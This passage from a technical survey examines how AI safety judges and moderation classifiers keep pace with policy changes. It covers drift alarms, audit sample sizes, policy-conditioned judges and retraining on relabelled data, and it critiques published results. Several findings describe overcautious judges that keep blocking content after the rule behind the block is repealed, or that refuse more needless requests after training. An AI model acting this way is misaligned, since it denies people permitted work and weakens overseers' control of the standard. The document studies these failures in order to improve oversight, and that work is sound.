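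In a harder test, a model trained on one collection of comments judged DynaHate, which contains examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. The share of missed toxic comments rose by 13.1 points, but the overall score reached only 0.2796, again below the alarm level of 0.30. This missed alarm is weaker evidence against the score, because a level of 0.25 would have caught the change, and the paper describes its alarm levels as choices about risk tolerance.

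After an alarm, *DriftGuard* updates the model with 800 examples, most of them likely misses or likely false alarms.

| | Recall, no update | Recall, random balanced update | Recall, *DriftGuard* update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 84.5% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| DynaHate | 71.1% | 81.7% | 85.2% |

Despite the gain on DynaHate, the published recall, accuracy and share of missed comments imply that the model wrongly flagged more harmless comments after the update, about 71% compared with 63% before. The same calculation shows no increase on Civil Comments. The paper also reports that the model missed fewer comments after the random update than after *DriftGuard*'s, which is inconsistent with the random update's lower recall on the same test comments.

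*DriftGuard* leaves policy changes to future work, and its design would handle only some of them. Tightening a rule would increase the share of missed violations, if the labels reflected the new rule. Loosening one would increase wrong blocks, which no monitor counts. For live use, where labels arrive late, the paper suggests substitutes such as lists of high-risk words or disagreement between models, but a word list written under the old rules would not reflect the new ones.

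### Audits, appeals and other signals

The quality of the labels a detector receives limits how well it can work. A company can pay for audits in which overseers label a random sample of all the cases the judge has decided, without seeing its verdicts. The company also gets cheaper signals from the people affected by the judge's decisions.

| Signal | What it finds best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
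| Random audits | Common changes in either direction | Changes to rare rules, and readings the auditors haven't adopted |
| Appeals | Loosening that users know about | Tightening, and loosening that users haven't heard of |
| User reports | Tightening that protects people who see the offending content | Loosening, and harm that nobody sees |
| Overrides | Changes in cases that reach a person | Confident verdicts that nobody reviews |
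| Disagreement between old and new judges | Changes already present in recent labels | Changes absent from those labels |

Appeals and reports give lopsided evidence because each depends on someone objecting to the verdict. Their totals can also change while the rules stay the same, for example when a group of users encourages its members to appeal.

Overrides, in which a person reverses the judge's verdict, can be misleading labels, even though someone with authority appears to have considered the case. A developer who overrides a blocked command may just want to finish a task. A reviewer who defers to the judge produces no override, and the company may mistake that for agreement.

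Comparing two judges makes better use of scarce labels. The survey by Gama and colleagues describes a method that pairs a stable model, trained on a long history, with a reactive model trained only on recent cases. If the reactive model becomes more accurate on new cases, the stable one is probably out of date. A company could run both judges on all its traffic and have overseers label cases where the judges differ. If they differ on 6,000 of 100,000 actions, including all 3,000 changed cases, half the labels would go to changed cases, compared with 3% in a random audit.

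This works only if the new judge's training labels come from reviewers who haven't seen the old judge's verdicts. Otherwise it would inherit much of the old standard. A judge trained on few recent labels would also make many mistakes, so a disagreement is a reason to ask an overseer, not evidence of a new rule. Random audits are still necessary because only they cover cases where every judge agrees and nobody complains.

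### How many cases to audit

In the running example, disagreement rises from p₀ = 4% to p₁ = 7%. Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and a 95% chance of an alarm if the rise is real. It cares only about increases, so the test is one-sided, and both requirements correspond to 1.645 standard deviations of the normal distribution. The number of cases it needs is

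n = [1.645 · (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

  = [1.645 · (0.196 + 0.255) / 0.03]² ≈ 612

About 600 randomly chosen, freshly labelled cases are enough to detect a rise in the disagreement rate from 4% to 7%. A company would expect 24 disagreements at the old rate and 42 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 33 or more, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% and the chance of detecting the rise is about 94%.

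This calculation assumes that the old 4% is known exactly. If the company has to estimate it from an earlier audit, it needs about 1,250 cases in each audit. An alarm shows only that disagreement has risen. The cause may be a new standard, a new mix of cases or a new auditor. The company can relabel older cases to find out which.

Auditors need far fewer labels to detect loosened rules if they sample blocked and approved actions separately. If a judge blocks 10,000 of 100,000 actions and the overseers now allow 3,000 of those, 30% of its blocks are out of date, and an audit of 50 blocks would find about 15. If the overseers instead forbid 3,000 of the actions it approves, only 3.3% of its 90,000 approvals are out of date. Random audits therefore share some of the weakness of appeals in detecting tightened rules, although labelling more approvals can overcome it.

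### Changes to a rare rule

Some changes affect only a small part of the traffic. Gama and colleagues mention spammers who start to use a phrase like "Facebook support", which used to appear in legitimate email. The right verdict then changes only for messages that contain the phrase.

Suppose one rule covers 0.5% of an agent's actions, such as those that change security settings, and the overseers reverse it completely. Disagreement on those actions rises from 4% to 96%, but overall disagreement rises only from 4% to 4.46%. A random audit of 600 actions contains three of these actions on average, and about one audit in twenty contains none. The alarm set at 33 disagreements would go off about 13% of the time, compared with 4% when nothing has changed. To detect this rise with the same reliability as before, the company would need nearly 21,000 labels.

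Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a set number of cases from each rule. If the company has twelve rules, it can use the same 600 labels to check 50 cases from each. At the usual 4% disagreement rate, it expects two disagreements per rule. A false alarm is more likely across twelve rules than for one, so the alarm threshold has to be stricter. If the company raises an alarm at seven or more disagreements under any rule, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 4%. The complete reversal would produce about 48 disagreements out of 50. Even if the overseers reversed only 30% of the verdicts under the rare rule, the company would detect the change more than 99% of the time.

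Common rules get fewer labels in exchange. A rule that covers 60% of actions would get about 360 of the 600 labels in a random audit but only 50 here, so a small change to it is harder to detect. The company must also weight the results by each rule's share of traffic to estimate overall disagreement.

Sorting cases by rule is harder than sampling them. If the company uses the judge or another model to do the sorting, actions that the model misclassifies will be missing from the right group. A newly forbidden kind of action may not have a group at all, because the old rules didn't mention it. The company should therefore still draw part of the audit sample at random from all traffic, and add extra cases for rules that rarely apply or where a mistake would do serious harm.

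## Giving the judge the current rules as text

Once a company knows that its standard has changed, it has to update the judge. A fixed-rule judge needs new labels and retraining, but with a policy-conditioned judge, the company in principle only has to replace the policy text.

A policy-conditioned judge computes its verdict as f(x, P), where x is the case and P is the text of the policy. When the overseers replace P_old with P_new, an ideal judge changes its verdict on the changed cases, C, and on no others:

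f(x, P_new) ≠ f(x, P_old) exactly when x is in C

The design doesn't guarantee this. A model can receive a text and still decide mostly from what it learned in training.

### How engineers build such a judge

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two language models that anyone can download and run. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about whether the content breaks the policy, and gives a verdict. A gaming forum could supply a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and a review site could use the same model with a rule about fake reviews.

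The models are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement fine-tuning, giving it content to label under a policy and rewarding it when its label matched that of human experts. If such training always pairs each kind of content with the same policy, a model can score well by memorising which content the experts reject, without using the policy.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to rule out this shortcut by training on contradictory labels. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they made three to five further versions of each policy by deleting single definitions or subcategories, for example by removing one group from those a hate-speech rule protects. They labelled the same posts under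 every version. A post can therefore be a violation in one training example and allowed in another, and only the accompanying policy shows which label is right.

This works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To check, the researchers had a language model reword each policy, labelled posts automatically under both wordings, and reviewed the mismatches by hand. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 90. Few rules like YouTube's instruction to weigh freedom of expression against harm would pass this test, because careful readers disagree about how to apply them.

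The resulting model has only 9 billion parameters, but its F1 on hate speech was 91, compared with 87 for GPT-4o. On harassment, its weakest subject, it scored 73 to GPT-4o's 30. The two tied at 84 on an outside hate-speech dataset. The researchers kept some posts and policy versions out of training for these tests, but the held-out policies were variants of the ones the model had trained on. The model's makers also ran the comparison themselves, and GPT-4o is now old.

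*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, applies a similar method to images and conversations. The team takes a labelled example, edits the rule that applies to it, and relabels the example under the edited rule. An edit may widen or narrow the rule, add an exemption, require more evidence of intent, or change which rule takes priority. The label changes for some examples and stays the same for others. Both kinds are necessary, because a model trained only on examples whose label changes could learn that any edit reverses the verdict. On a test with changing rules, SingGuard was right 74.15% of the time, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

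### What a text edit saves and what it misses

OpenAI can change its policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, and it often launches a product under strict rules that it adjusts later. With a policy-conditioned judge, LinkedIn's swap of the rulings on cryptocurrency and prescription drugs would require editing only a few lines of policy text.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth building for complex risks. It also acknowledges that reasoning about every case takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total compute.

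OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to label each item correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of items right, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. An item counts as wrong if the model mislabels it under any one policy, so accuracy on a single policy is probably much higher.

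To save computing power, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology or self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. These classifiers are fixed-rule judges. If a tightened rule covers a kind of content that they don't pick out, Safety Reasoner never receives it and can't apply the new rule. Audits therefore need to include content that the classifiers didn't pick out.

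Editing the text also can't update the judge on changes that nobody has written down. When reviewers come to interpret a rule differently, or public tolerance of strong language shifts, P stays the same. If a rule prohibits "offensive" jokes, the judge's idea of what counts as offensive still comes from its training data, so a policy-conditioned judge is still partly a fixed-rule judge. Some systems supply past decisions along with the rules to clarify such words, but past decisions can go out of date too.

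### Deleting one clause

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether judges follow the text they receive. They took conversations that broke a rule on a supplied list, deleted only that rule, and asked the judges for a new verdict, which should then be "safe".

| Model | F1 with the full list | Verdicts that correctly changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 55.1 | 82% |
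| DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained for custom policies | 56.6 | 36% |

The specialised guardrail did worst. It found violations under the full list about as well as the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, so the gap between 36% and 82% is hard to attribute to general ability. The 64% for plain Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret because that model was so poor at finding violations to begin with.

If a company repealed a rule that had blocked 3,000 actions a month, a judge that failed as often as DynaGuard would still block about 1,920 of them. Some of DynaGuard's apparent failures could be correct decisions if another listed rule also covered the conversation and the dataset's labels missed it, but that would have affected the other two models too.

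All three models did use the list. When Li and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and the models called most conversations safe. DynaGuard seems to have responded more to having a list than to the rules on it. Reordering the rules also lowered its accuracy from 81.65% to 74.23%, but did not lower the accuracy of the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training has reduced an ability that ordinary models keep, but one guardrail is weak evidence for that. CoPE's training data included deletions of single subcategories, so a specialised model trained that way may well do better.

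### Changing the tone and changing only the wording

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote whole policies and had language models judge whether recorded actions by AI agents were safe. In one comparison, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For instance, "must not" became "should avoid", and "any violation" became "clear and significant violations". In another, they changed only the wording, by rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each of these rewordings preserved the meaning.

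Language models sometimes answer the same prompt differently, so the researchers reran identical prompts and subtracted this noise:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewording − share that change on a rerun

| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Changed on a rerun | Excess flips, all rewordings | Excess flips, worst type of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
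| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 6.3% | −0.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 1.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 32.0% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

The move from strict to lenient changed 516 verdicts across the five judges, 515 of them from unsafe to safe. The paper's summary gives 9.1% as the largest effect of harmless rewordings, which was DeepSeek's figure when the exceptions were moved to the front. However, the detailed results include 10.4% for Gemini.

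In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient policy changed more than three times as many verdicts as the worst rewording for every judge. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". GPT-5.6-sol changed no more verdicts after a harmless rewording than on a rerun, so its flips under rewording are probably ordinary noise, although Weng and colleagues criticize it because 31% of them fell on clear cases.

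A more serious doubt is that a judge could produce the 515 flips in the right direction simply by letting more through whenever a policy sounds milder. The people who labelled the main benchmark gave different strict and lenient verdicts on only about 10% of its cases, which the researchers oversampled to make up half of their main sample. If such cases also made up half of the 200 in the strict-to-lenient comparison, at least 41 of DeepSeek's 141 changed verdicts were on cases where the labellers gave the same verdict under both standards. The benchmark's two standards may not match those in the rewritten policies, so this is only weak evidence that judges overreact to tone.

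Adding version numbers, dates and review notes to the policy, none of which affect the rules, also changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest figure, and its verdicts also vary the most on reruns. Its excess was the smallest of the four cheaper judges under one policy and the largest under another. A company can't assume that a judge's published score will hold for its own rules.

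### Reversing a criterion

If a judge follows the written criteria it is given, reversing a criterion should reverse its verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 1,000 medical conversations, each with an answer and a criterion for judging it. They had a language model reverse each criterion and left the answers unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict as expected for 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA.

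In most of the failures, the judge ruled that the answer failed both the criterion and its reversal. This happened in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the LLaMA pairs. Such a ruling can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". Reversing the criterion to "does not recommend antibiotics" avoids this problem, because that is true whenever the original is false. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but any pairs like the antibiotics example would make the judge look worse than it was.

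The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, was also weak in general. Given the same criterion and two answers, one written to satisfy it and one written to violate it, the judge changed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how current large models respond to a new rule.

### Why tone is easier to follow than a single clause

The deletion test and the strict-to-lenient test seem to conflict, but a simple model can produce both results. Suppose a judge blocks a case when this sum is above zero:

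score = h(x) + g(P) + m(x, P)

Here h is how bad the case looks given the judge's training, g is how strict the policy sounds overall, and m is how well the case matches a particular clause. The table uses invented values for one post.

| Policy supplied | h | g | m | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Block |
| Strict policy without the matching clause | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Block (wrong) |
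| No policy | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | Allow |
| Lenient version of the whole policy | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | Allow |

A milder tone lowers g for every case, so many verdicts change, nearly all in the same direction. Deleting a clause changes only m, and only for the few cases the clause covered. In those cases, the judge has to work out that no remaining clause applies, even though the post still looks bad by the standards the judge learned in training.

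None of these studies measured the three quantities separately. Weng and colleagues also tested commercial systems, while Li and colleagues tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so some of the contrast may come from differences in the models' ability.

A change to a single number is hard for a judge to pick up, because the policy's tone stays the same. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested a small classifier with separate outputs for whether an agent's action complies with a rule and whether it is safe. The test shortened the limit on how long data may be kept from 90 days to 30. The compliance output still marked all six newly forbidden actions as compliant. The safety output marked all six as unsafe, but it did the same for six actions that kept data for 14 days, which both limits allow, an error that a test of only the newly forbidden actions would have missed.

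With Hu and colleagues' system, a company can also edit the wrong text. The component that decides whether to allow an action uses a separate default policy, so editing the detailed rules changes how the system diagnoses an action but not whether it blocks the action.

### Unfamiliar rules and long policies

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, made it harder for models to rely on their training by writing some policies in invented terms. Their benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies. One has independent rules, one adds exceptions and conditions, and one puts rules of the same kinds into a fictional framework that the policy defines. The model must list exactly the rules the conversation breaks.

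| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact match is a strict measure. The policies with invented frameworks have 33 rules on average, and a model that judged each rule correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only about 13% of the time (0.94³³). Few real revisions introduce a whole new vocabulary. Many loosenings add or widen an exception, as YouTube's did, so the middle column is closer to ordinary practice. A common mistake in that column was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled it, although the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply.

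Asking about one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. The researchers had organised the relevant rules for the model in advance, which may explain part of the gain. The method takes many more calls to the model, since these policies have about 29 rules each.

Asking about each rule separately should also help when a rule is deleted. If the judge checks each rule in its own call and ordinary software combines the answers, deleting a rule removes its question, so the rule can no longer affect the verdict.

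*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a related setup, in which a judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about a report and the report passes only if every answer is yes. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed about 96% of correct reports under a handwritten checklist. It passed about 4% when a language model wrote the checklist and asked for things the task had never required. Two other Claude models gave similar results. These judges evidently applied the checklist they received, including its unreasonable demands.

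If a report must pass all ten questions, and each question wrongly fails 5% of good reports independently of the others, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of good reports pass. A team that adds a clause after every incident can therefore end up with a very strict judge, even though each clause looks harmless.

### An acceptance test for a revised text

Before relying on text edits, a company can make small trial edits to its own policy and check how the judge responds to each. Every trial needs some cases whose verdict should change and some whose verdict should stay the same.

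| Trial edit | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one clause | Remove the ban on advertising supplements | Advertisements that only this clause forbade become allowed, and those that also break another rule stay blocked |
| Add one clause | Forbid posts that mention the colour of a car | The judge blocks those posts and changes no other verdict |
| Reverse one clause | Change "users may not promote cryptocurrency" to "users may promote cryptocurrency" | Cases that this clause alone decides change, and all others stay the same |
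| Reword without changing the meaning | Use synonyms, reorder the clauses, move the exceptions, add a version number | No more verdicts change than on a rerun of the same text |

An arbitrary prohibition, such as the one on car colours, is useful because nothing in the judge's training would lead it to block such posts, so a correct result can only come from the text. For reversals, the team has to avoid the antibiotics problem and choose cases that the clause decides.

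If a revision changes a number, the trial should include cases on both sides of the old and the new limit. For Hu and colleagues' retention rule, the right verdicts are:

| Data kept for | Limit of 90 days | Limit of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Allowed | Allowed |
| 60 days | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 120 days | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A judge that has only become stricter about data retention gets the 14-day case wrong, and one that has ignored the edit gets the 60-day case wrong. Running the same trial with the limit raised from 30 days to 90 tests whether the judge follows a loosened rule. Cases at 30 and 31 days would also show whether the wording makes clear if the thirtieth day is within the limit.

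The policy should also state how to judge cases that no clause mentions. SingGuard's design allows the model to label them safe. If a policy omits this, a judge that keeps blocking a post after the clause prohibiting it is removed may be following a reasonable reading of the remaining text.

Fifty cases are plenty to expose a judge that handles deletions as badly as DynaGuard, since only about 18 of the 50 verdicts would change. Testing harmless rewordings takes more cases because the effect is smaller. If 5% of verdicts change on a rerun, the formula for audits gives about 290 cases to detect a rise to 10%. These cases take little work to check because the team compares the judge's new verdicts with its earlier ones and needs no human labels.

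Trial edits show whether the judge responds to the text, but not whether the real revision expresses what the overseers meant. To check that, the team runs the judge with the new text on a reference set that experts have relabelled, as Pinterest does, and scores the changed and unchanged cases separately.

When the scores are poor, someone has to rewrite the policy. Asgari and colleagues found that using a language model for this can change the standard substantially. They had a model review a handwritten checklist that passed 97% of correct reports. The model added requirements, such as that reports include advice on how to fix each security flaw, and the pass rate for correct reports fell to 6%. In another case, the model deleted a question as too vague, although it came from human labels and caught omissions that no other question covered.

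To prevent this, the researchers put every proposed revision through a set of gates, much as programmers test a change to software before accepting it:

1. A regression test applies the revised checklist to cases with human labels and compares the results with those of the earlier version.
2. A freeze protects questions that came from human labels.
3. An attribution step calculates how much each question contributes to correct and mistaken failures.

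If k questions fail a report, each gets 1/k of the credit if the report was flawed, or 1/k of the blame if it was correct. A question gets full credit when it is the only one to fail a flawed report, which would pass without it. Of the 186 questions that the model deleted during its reviews, 78 had each caught a flawed report that no other question failed, and only two carried any blame.

In a test on simulated security reports with all three gates, nine out of ten series of revisions that would otherwise have drifted stayed within five percentage points of their starting quality. The method should work for other policies if the judge answers each rule separately.

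These gates protect the existing standard, so a company has to adjust them before changing it. A regression test with old labels would reject a correct loosening, because it would count every newly permitted case as a missed violation. The overseers need to relabel the test cases under the new rules and unfreeze any question that enforces a repealed rule. The team can then use blame to find the clause behind most of the remaining wrong blocks.

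If the judge still blocks cases after the team removes the only clause that applied to them, rewriting the text further is unlikely to help much. The team can try asking the judge about one rule at a time or switch to a stronger model. Otherwise, it has to train the judge on new human decisions.

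## Retraining the judge on new human decisions

A company that has to retrain its judge usually has a large archive of labels from before the rule change, and most of them are still right. In the running example, 97% of verdicts stay the same. The other 3% are hard to identify, because a label that records only "blocked" or "allowed" doesn't show whether the rule change affects it.

### Which old labels survive

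A label is more useful if it records the clause it rests on. Suppose a policy has K clauses, and v_k(x) is 1 if case x breaks clause k and 0 if it doesn't. If breaking any one clause is enough, the right verdict is to block x when

max(v_1(x), …, v_K(x)) = 1

When the overseers delete a clause, software can drop that clause's value from the old labels and recompute each verdict without asking anyone. Adding a clause is harder because the old labels have no value for it. Cases that break another clause stay blocked, but any case that was previously allowed might break the new one.

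Suppose an archive has 100,000 labels, 10,000 of them blocks, and 500 of those blocks are based on one clause. Deleting that clause affects at most 500 labels, but adding a new clause means searching through the 90,000 allowed cases. Similarly, if the company adds an exception to an existing clause, it only has to review the blocks under that clause, but if it widens a definition, it must review the allowed cases again.

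Recomputing verdicts works only if labellers list every clause that a case breaks. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, moderators tag each violating video with its type of violation, according to *VLM as Policy* (2025). If the company repealed the rule behind a tag, someone would still have to check whether the tagged videos broke another rule. The name of a category isn't enough either. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper on an image-moderation model, shows images that an earlier dataset labelled "violence" but that did not violate the new model's policy on "violence and gore". Labels should therefore cite the exact clause and policy version.

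In 2023 Mullick and colleagues built a judge by splitting a spam policy into 17 themes, turning each into a yes-or-no question for a language model, and having ordinary software combine the answers. To simulate new clauses, they trained the system on some themes and tested it on others. At a threshold where 95% of its blocks were correct, it caught 34% of the spam, compared with 11% for an ordinary classifier. With training labels for every theme, it caught 48%. On one new theme, the sale of human body parts, a version of the system caught only 21% of violations, so new clauses still needed their own labels.

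### Finding the labels that changed

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how moderators at Xiaohongshu, another Chinese platform, look for old cases that a revised rule affects. They supply example posts, and an embedding model, which represents meaning as a list of numbers, retrieves stored posts with similar meanings. They also search for keywords, such as the rule's main subjects, and then relabel the affected posts. In the researchers' test, four new exemptions to a policy on hostility between men and women, including one for posts that only give legal information, changed 10,000 of 50,000 labels.

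A conventionally trained model's average recall across four risk levels fell from 77% to 66% after the change. That is close to the roughly 63% expected from a model that nobody had updated, which would keep its 77% on the unchanged four-fifths of posts and get a few of the others right by chance. The drop is therefore better evidence of how much keeping old labels lowers recall than of how well retraining works.

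The table compares five ways to retrain a judge from an archive of 100,000 labels after a rule change has made 3,000 of them wrong. It assumes that a search for affected cases returns 6,000 cases, including 2,700 of the 3,000 with wrong labels.

| Method | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | 100,000 human labels, or about 1,700 hours at a minute each | The old judge stays in use for longer, and labellers make new mistakes |
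| Relabel likely changed cases | 6,000 human labels | 300 stale labels remain |
| Discard labels from before the change | Enough new labels to cover every rule | The company loses 97,000 correct labels, and accuracy on unchanged rules drops |
| Give recent labels more weight | Some new labels | With too little weight the old rule wins, and with too much a few labelling mistakes can decide a verdict |
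| Have a slower policy-conditioned judge relabel everything | 100,000 model verdicts and a human audit | The retrained judge copies the slower judge's errors |

Relabelling the likely changed cases is usually the best value if the search is good. The harm from the 300 stale labels the search missed depends on what they have in common. If they are scattered, the 2,700 corrected labels would outweigh them, because large datasets smooth out scattered mistakes, as Palla and colleagues note. But if the search missed them because they are all images without searchable text, the judge will keep applying the old rule to such images. A random sample of 1,000 of the 94,000 cases that the search didn't return would contain only about three stale labels. A second search with different examples would probably find more.

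Adding new labels without correcting the old ones does very little. If overseers label 1,000 random cases under the new rules, the correct verdict will have changed in about 30 of them, and the archive has 3,000 old labels that contradict those 30. A judge that learns the frequency of each verdict would give the new verdict a probability of about 1% in such cases. Each new label would need more than 100 times the weight of an old one for the judge to favor the new verdict.

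The old rule can also return long after a successful update. If engineers correct the judge but not the archive of labels, the next model they train from the archive will learn the old rule again. The company should correct the archive too and keep the earlier labels as a separate version.

### Training on old and new rules together

If the new labels cover only the new rules, a model trained on them alone tends to become less accurate on the others, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on advertisements at Tencent after the company added five categories of violation, including tutoring advertisements that play on parents' anxiety. Many old advertisements broke the new rules but still had the label "compliant". The table shows results for versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

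| Training | Recall, old rules | Recall, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels only | 85.8% | 44.3% |
| New labels only | 43.2% | 74.8% |
| New labels plus about 40% of the old ones | 78.5% | 73.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| ARGUS | 84.1% | 83.6% |

Training on the new labels alone halved recall on the old rules. A company that discarded its archive and then labelled a random sample of current traffic would probably lose less recall, because that sample would include violations of the old rules too.

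Mixing in old labels prevented most of the forgetting but slightly lowered recall on the new rules, perhaps because some of the old labels were out of date. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. This helps when a company adds a rule, as Tencent did, but after a repeal it would also discourage changes to the weights that encode the repealed rule.

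ARGUS corrects old labels by staging a debate between models. The model in training argues that an old advertisement breaks a new rule, and a second model defends the advertisement. A third, the umpire, decides after consulting the new policy and some expert-labelled examples. Training rewards the first model for matching the umpire's verdict and reasoning. A later round examines advertisements that the model calls compliant but gives a fairly high probability of being in violation.

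In a live test, human checks found that the share of violations getting through fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and wrong blocks fell from 0.35% to 0.32%. But the test compared results with those of the model already in production, so it can't show that the debate works better than ordinary retraining. The umpire is also a policy-conditioned judge, and if it misreads a new rule, its mistake enters the training data as a correction.

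Some conflicts between old and new labels are avoidable. An old label of "compliant" doesn't cover a rule that didn't exist at the time, so the archive should leave that rule blank. If the judge has a separate output for each rule, training can skip the blanks and still use the rest of the label. A judge with only one output can't do this because it learns one verdict for the whole case.

### Using a slower judge as a teacher

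A policy-conditioned judge that is too slow for every live case can still label a training set for a small, fast classifier.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, use a similar method on models that answer users' requests. A teacher model receives a safety policy with each request, and a student from the same starting model receives only the request. Another language model writes requests that break the policy. The researchers keep those on which the policy matters most, according to the score

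s(x) = ℓ(student's answer) − ℓ(teacher's answer)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to an answer. A high score means that the student strongly prefers its own answer to the one the policy calls for. The student then writes answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.5% to 7.0%, compared with 19.3% when the researchers only put the policy in the prompt. General ability stayed about the same, but the model's score on a test of unnecessary refusals worsened from 94.4 to 88.8. All the training requests broke the policy, so the student had little chance to learn what the policy doesn't prohibit. A company training a judge should include cases that a new rule doesn't affect and, after a rule is loosened, cases that the teacher now allows.

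The slow judge can also help find changed cases. A company can run it on the archive with the old policy text and then the new one, and have overseers relabel the cases where its verdicts differ. But a slow judge that handled deleted clauses as badly as DynaGuard, the guardrail that wrongly kept 64% of its old verdicts, would miss most of the newly allowed cases. If the company used that judge's verdicts directly as labels, the classifier would learn the repealed rule from labels dated after the repeal.

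*Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes a way to check a teacher for this problem. The researchers first ask a model to classify posts without any policy, which reveals its trained tendencies. They then test a looser policy only on posts the model removed, and a stricter one only on posts it allowed. This way the model gets no credit for verdicts it would have given anyway.

### How many recent labels to use during gradual drift

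When a standard drifts gradually, there is no date that separates good labels from bad ones. More labels reduce random error, but the older ones reflect an earlier standard. In the theoretical literature on learning drifting concepts, the error of a model trained on the latest n labels has a bound of the order of

E(n) = √(d/n) + nD

Here d measures the complexity of the model, and D is the share of verdicts that change between one label and the next. The first term is the error from having too few labels. The second comes from the age of the labels, since the oldest of n labels was made under a standard that may differ from the current one on a share nD of cases.

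To find the best n, set the derivative to zero:

−½ · √d · n^(−3/2) + D = 0

n* = (√d / (2D))^(2/3)

With d = 10 and D = 0.000001, n* is about 13,600.

| Labels used | √(d/n) | nD | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 13,600 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

These numbers are only a guide to scale, because the bound leaves out constant factors and no one has measured D for a moderation team. The formula is still useful for comparing situations. If the standard drifts ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 2,900 labels. If a company labels twice as fast, the standard drifts half as much between labels, so D halves. The best window then contains 59% more labels but covers 21% less time.

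The formula doesn't suit an abrupt change, because it assumes that labels get worse gradually with age. When a rule changes on a single day, all earlier labels for the affected cases are equally outdated, whether they are a day or a year old, and labels for other cases are as good as before.

Suppose the change reverses 3% of verdicts, and the company has 100,000 old labels and 1,000 new ones. Taking the first term at face value, training on the new labels alone gives an error of about 0.10. Training on all the labels gives about 0.04, which is 0.01 plus 0.03 for the changed cases. By this measure, the company should keep all its old labels until it has more than 6,000 new ones, although the judge would get every changed case wrong in the meantime. Removing or correcting only the affected 3% of old labels avoids this trade-off, but a window based on age can't separate them from the rest.

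### Preference drift in reward models

Reward models learn from comparisons that a developer may have collected over several years. Standard training counts an old comparison as much as a new one, so if raters' preferences have changed, the contradictions look like random noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give each comparison less weight as it ages. Suppose that at time t_i a rater saw prompt x_i and preferred answer a_i to answer b_i. If T is the present, the reward model r is trained to minimise

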